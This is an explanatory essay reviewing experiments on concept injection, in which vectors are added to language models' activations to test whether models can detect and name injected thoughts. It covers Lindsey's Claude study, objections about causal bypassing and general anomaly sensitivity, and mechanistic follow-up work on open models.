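Fine-tuning makes lasting changes to a model and may teach it a description of itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by leaving the parameters of Claude models unchanged. He instead added concepts to their activations while they answered, and asked whether they noticed.

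### How concept injection works

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. To find the pattern for "all caps", Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt containing text in capitals and subtracted those for a control prompt. The difference is roughly what the capitals contribute to the activations.

For a larger test he took 50 random words. For each word *c*, he recorded the activations *a*(*c*) that followed the request "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting pattern, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations *h* at one layer:

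$$v_c = a(c)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\neq c}\,a(b), \qquad h \leftarrow h+\alpha\,v_c$$

In the prompt, the experimenters tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. When they added the "all caps" pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, and related it to loudness or shouting. Without the pattern, it replied that it detected nothing.

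A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model can also notice an injection by reading its own output. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and only then concluded that something was wrong.

At the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. They raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%. In one of the odd failures, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

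Success also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept. He ran all these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not hold for Anthropic's current models.

### Lindsey's criteria and his other experiments

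Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report must be accurate and grounded in the state it describes. It must be internal, meaning the model does not infer its state from what it has already written. It must also rest on a "metacognitive representation", in which the model registers the state as its own before describing it.

If a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" simply because that word has become the most likely. It can do this without having registered a thought about love. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought is a harder test, because a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey regards success on that question as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, and concedes that he has no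 direct evidence.

His other experiments tested related abilities:

- Models could often name a word injected while they read an unrelated sentence and still copy out the sentence correctly.
- When the researcher put an out-of-place word such as "bread" in Opus 4.1's mouth, it usually called the word an accident. If he had injected "bread" into its earlier activations, it more often claimed to have meant it.
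- Told to think about aquariums while writing something else, models represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to.

The "bread" result suggests that the model checks its output against a record of what it was about to say. This check was most sensitive to injection at a layer just over halfway through the model, while detection of injected thoughts peaked at a different layer. Lindsey concludes that the model uses several narrow mechanisms rather than one general faculty.

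### How the method differs from training preferences

Claude's parameters are identical in injection and control trials, so stored self-knowledge cannot explain why its answers differ between them. The weight experiments have no equivalent comparison, because nobody can remove a trained preference for one answer while leaving any stored description of it in place.

A drawback of concept injection is that it is artificial. Models don't encounter injected concepts in ordinary use, but they routinely choose between options, as they did in Plunkett's study. Lindsey asked about a single temporary concept, and a correct answer was "yes" and a word naming it. Plunkett and his co-authors asked about 500 lasting preferences, each with a sign and a size, so a vague sense that something was there would have earned no credit.

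### Whether detection escapes causal bypassing

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, initially considered Lindsey's experiment the only one that effectively excluded a bypass, in which an intervention produces the report without going through the internal state being reported. They distinguished detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so naming the concept proves little. But a pattern for bread or capital letters is unrelated to the idea of being injected, and they could see no way for it to produce the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought" except through the altered state.

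They later added a note, citing a reader's comment, that even detection might not avoid the problem. Injecting the concept "bread" could make a model more likely to talk about bread, and answering "yes" to the prompt lets it name a concept. The model could therefore say "yes" because it is planning a sentence about bread, rather than because it has noticed anything unusual.

Lindsey tested this route by changing the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected no thought. The model could now mention bread after either answer, so the urge to do so no longer favoured "yes". Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in nine of 50 trials (18%). That is a small number of successes, but Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a similar prompt with two open models and 500 concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, and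 found that detection stayed at moderate rates without false alarms, including when the prompt penalised any mention of a concept.

Injection may also simply disturb the model enough to weaken whatever answer it was about to give. The normal answer to the detection question is "no", so weakening it would produce some "yes" answers. Lindsey checked for this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and found no more "yes" answers than usual. In *Introspection or entropy?*, Agastya Sridharan objects that counting answers can hide such an effect.

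The objection depends on how probabilities behave near zero, where a given increase in an answer's score barely changes its probability. Models choose between answers according to scores, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose that injection raises the score for "yes" by 3 on every question. If "yes" started 2 points below "no", its probability rises from 12% to 73%. If it started 10 points below, as it might for "Is the Earth flat?", its probability stays below 0.1%.

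Sridharan therefore compared the scores themselves in 14 open models. On average, injection pushed answers to the detection question towards "yes" about as much as it pushed answers to factual questions (difference 0.01, 95% interval −0.14 to 0.16). The difference varied widely between models, from −2.83 to +4.14. In several models, injection pushed answers to questions with a confident "yes", such as "Is the Earth round?", towards "no", as one would expect if injection weakens confidence in general.

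These results make a "yes" from a small open model weak evidence of detection, but they cast less doubt on a "yes" from a larger one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, looked at the middle layers of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on trials where the models finally answered "no". In those layers, injection had often raised the odds of "yes" on the detection question to between 10 and 1,000 times their normal level, but it lowered the odds of "yes" on simple questions with an obvious "no" answer. Sridharan also averaged over seven layers spread through each model, which could dilute an effect that peaked sharply at one layer in Claude.

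However, the results of Lederman and Mahowald's own controls depended heavily on the layer. At many layers, Qwen with an injected concept was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it answered "yes" more often about itself, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. At such layers, it still reported injections more often than it made these false claims, so some of the detection seems to be real, but raw detection rates overstate the ability.

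### Detecting an injection or detecting something odd

Even if a model detects something, it may be detecting only that its state is unusual. In Lindsey's design, only the trials with an injection were unusual, so a model that responded to anything unusual would score as well as one that could tell when somebody had altered its activations.

Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". In these trials, they left the activations alone and put text before the question telling the model, among other things, that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in every response. They used open models because nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's activations.

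With only two answers available, injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 10.9% of real injection trials and on 48.5% of gaslight trials. The researchers then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, and the models still failed to separate the two. With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

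| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When the researchers injected a concept, Llama usually reported that something had happened but attributed it to the prompt about as often as to the injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity would explain the successes in the original design. They do not claim that the models lack introspection, and they add that even passing the three-way test would not establish second-order computation.

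Two features of the experiment limit what it implies about Claude. The gaslight text was visible to the model, which could choose the right answer just by reading it. A wrong answer may therefore show confusion about the options as much as a lack of access to internal states. The injections also came very early in the network. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best results came from layer 2 of 80, where changing the activations is fairly similar to changing the words. Lindsey's injections worked best two thirds of the way through, and a model might more easily distinguish those from a strange prompt.

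Researchers also disagree about what the experiment needs to show, and better detection rates would not settle the disagreement. Lindsey suggests that Claude may have an anomaly detector, which responds when activations do not fit their context, and a model can meet his criteria by registering only that a thought is unusual. Singh and colleagues argue that a rule that reports tampering whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold would be just as reliable without monitoring anything.

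### Detection without knowing what was injected

Lederman and Mahowald mainly found that the two open models often detected an injection but failed to identify the concept. They tested 821 concepts across many layers and strengths, with over 61,000 trials for Qwen alone. At the layer where Qwen detected the most injections, it reported one on 53.9% of coherent trials, but it named the right concept on at most 13.9% at any layer. It reported no injections in 30 control trials.

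The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen guessed common, concrete and pleasant things, and 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, one would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean".

Three further results point the same way:

- The researchers replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the injected word. This hint improved naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4.
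- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often after injections in the later layers.
- Wrong guesses appeared around the twelfth word of the answer. Correct ones came later, at about the forty-third word for one injection layer.

Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model first detects a disturbance without identifying its content, and that the continuing injection later causes it to answer with the right word. Morris and Plunkett suspected the same bypass when models name the injected concept. This may not fully explain the results. Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the injection only to an earlier part of the conversation and switched it off before the model answered. They still found information about the concept that the model could use to pick it from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply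 that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising where they came from.

### A mechanism for detection

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its "yes". They injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and found that the answer depended on two groups of internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of input. "Gate" features, mostly from layer 45 onwards, promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers", in the layers just after the injection, respond to disturbances in particular directions. There are hundreds of thousands of these carriers, each contributing a little. When an injection activates some of them, they suppress the gates, and the model no longer defaults to "no".

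The researchers tested this account by intervening on the gates. When they reset the top gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate activity into runs without an injection, the model wrongly reported one up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept depended largely on other mechanisms in later layers, consistent with the split Lederman and Mahowald observed.

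The best evidence against the idea that injection merely nudges the model towards "yes" is that, for 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts the researchers tried, the difference between the two patterns triggered detection whether they added or subtracted it. If a pattern worked by pushing along a single "yes" direction, subtracting it should push towards "no". The mechanism looks like a detector of disturbances in many directions. Singh and colleagues doubt whether such a detector represents the disturbance as something happening to the model, and the findings about the circuit do not settle the question.

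The ability to detect injections came from a particular stage of training. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma claimed an injection on 42.3% of control trials and about as often on trials with a real injection. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish each stage, began to tell the two apart only with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ordinary questioning also seems to underestimate the ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. Low rates like Claude's 20% may therefore partly reflect a trained reluctance to claim inner states.

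### What carries over to the weight reports

Lindsey sees a possible link between his results and the fine-tuning studies. He cites work by Atticus Wang and colleagues, who made a model risk-seeking by training only a vector added to its activations, and found that the model could still describe itself as risk-seeking. He thinks this suggests that such self-knowledge partly depends on mechanisms like those in his experiments. But a vector that makes a model choose risky options might also directly make it more likely to talk about risk, just as injecting "bread" makes it more likely to talk about bread.

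In Lindsey's experiment, detecting that a concept was injected is the result that best resists the bypassing objection, but it is also the least like reporting weights. An anomaly detector could register that something is unusual, but not that Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −35. Macbeth's preferences also should not register as anomalous in a model fine-tuned on his choices, since they are now its normal way of deciding for him. To report the weights, the model needs access to content, which the open models mostly lacked when they guessed "apple". Naming the injected concept is closer to reporting weights, but there the intervention can supply the answer by itself.

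Success in one task also doesn't imply a general ability that would help in the other. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that a system could have a separate mechanism for each state it can report, and no access to the rest. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show that some of these tasks may be easy. They disturbed one of nine sentences as OLMo 3 32B read them, then asked the model which one. It was right 89.6% of the time, but a simple classifier reading its activations reached 99.1%, and a classifier did better than chance even on networks with random parameters. A disturbance leaves a much more obvious trace than the weight a model gives to a condo's ceiling height.

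The injection results make it harder to dismiss the weight reports by arguing that language models cannot report on their internal states at all. Lederman and Mahowald accept that open models can introspect on injections, but caution that self-knowledge of preferences may rely mainly on other mechanisms. Lindsey proposes extending his method to representations of preferences, which would connect the two lines of work. Such an experiment would need to show that an injected preference changes the reported weight by changing how the model chooses, not just by making a particular number more likely.
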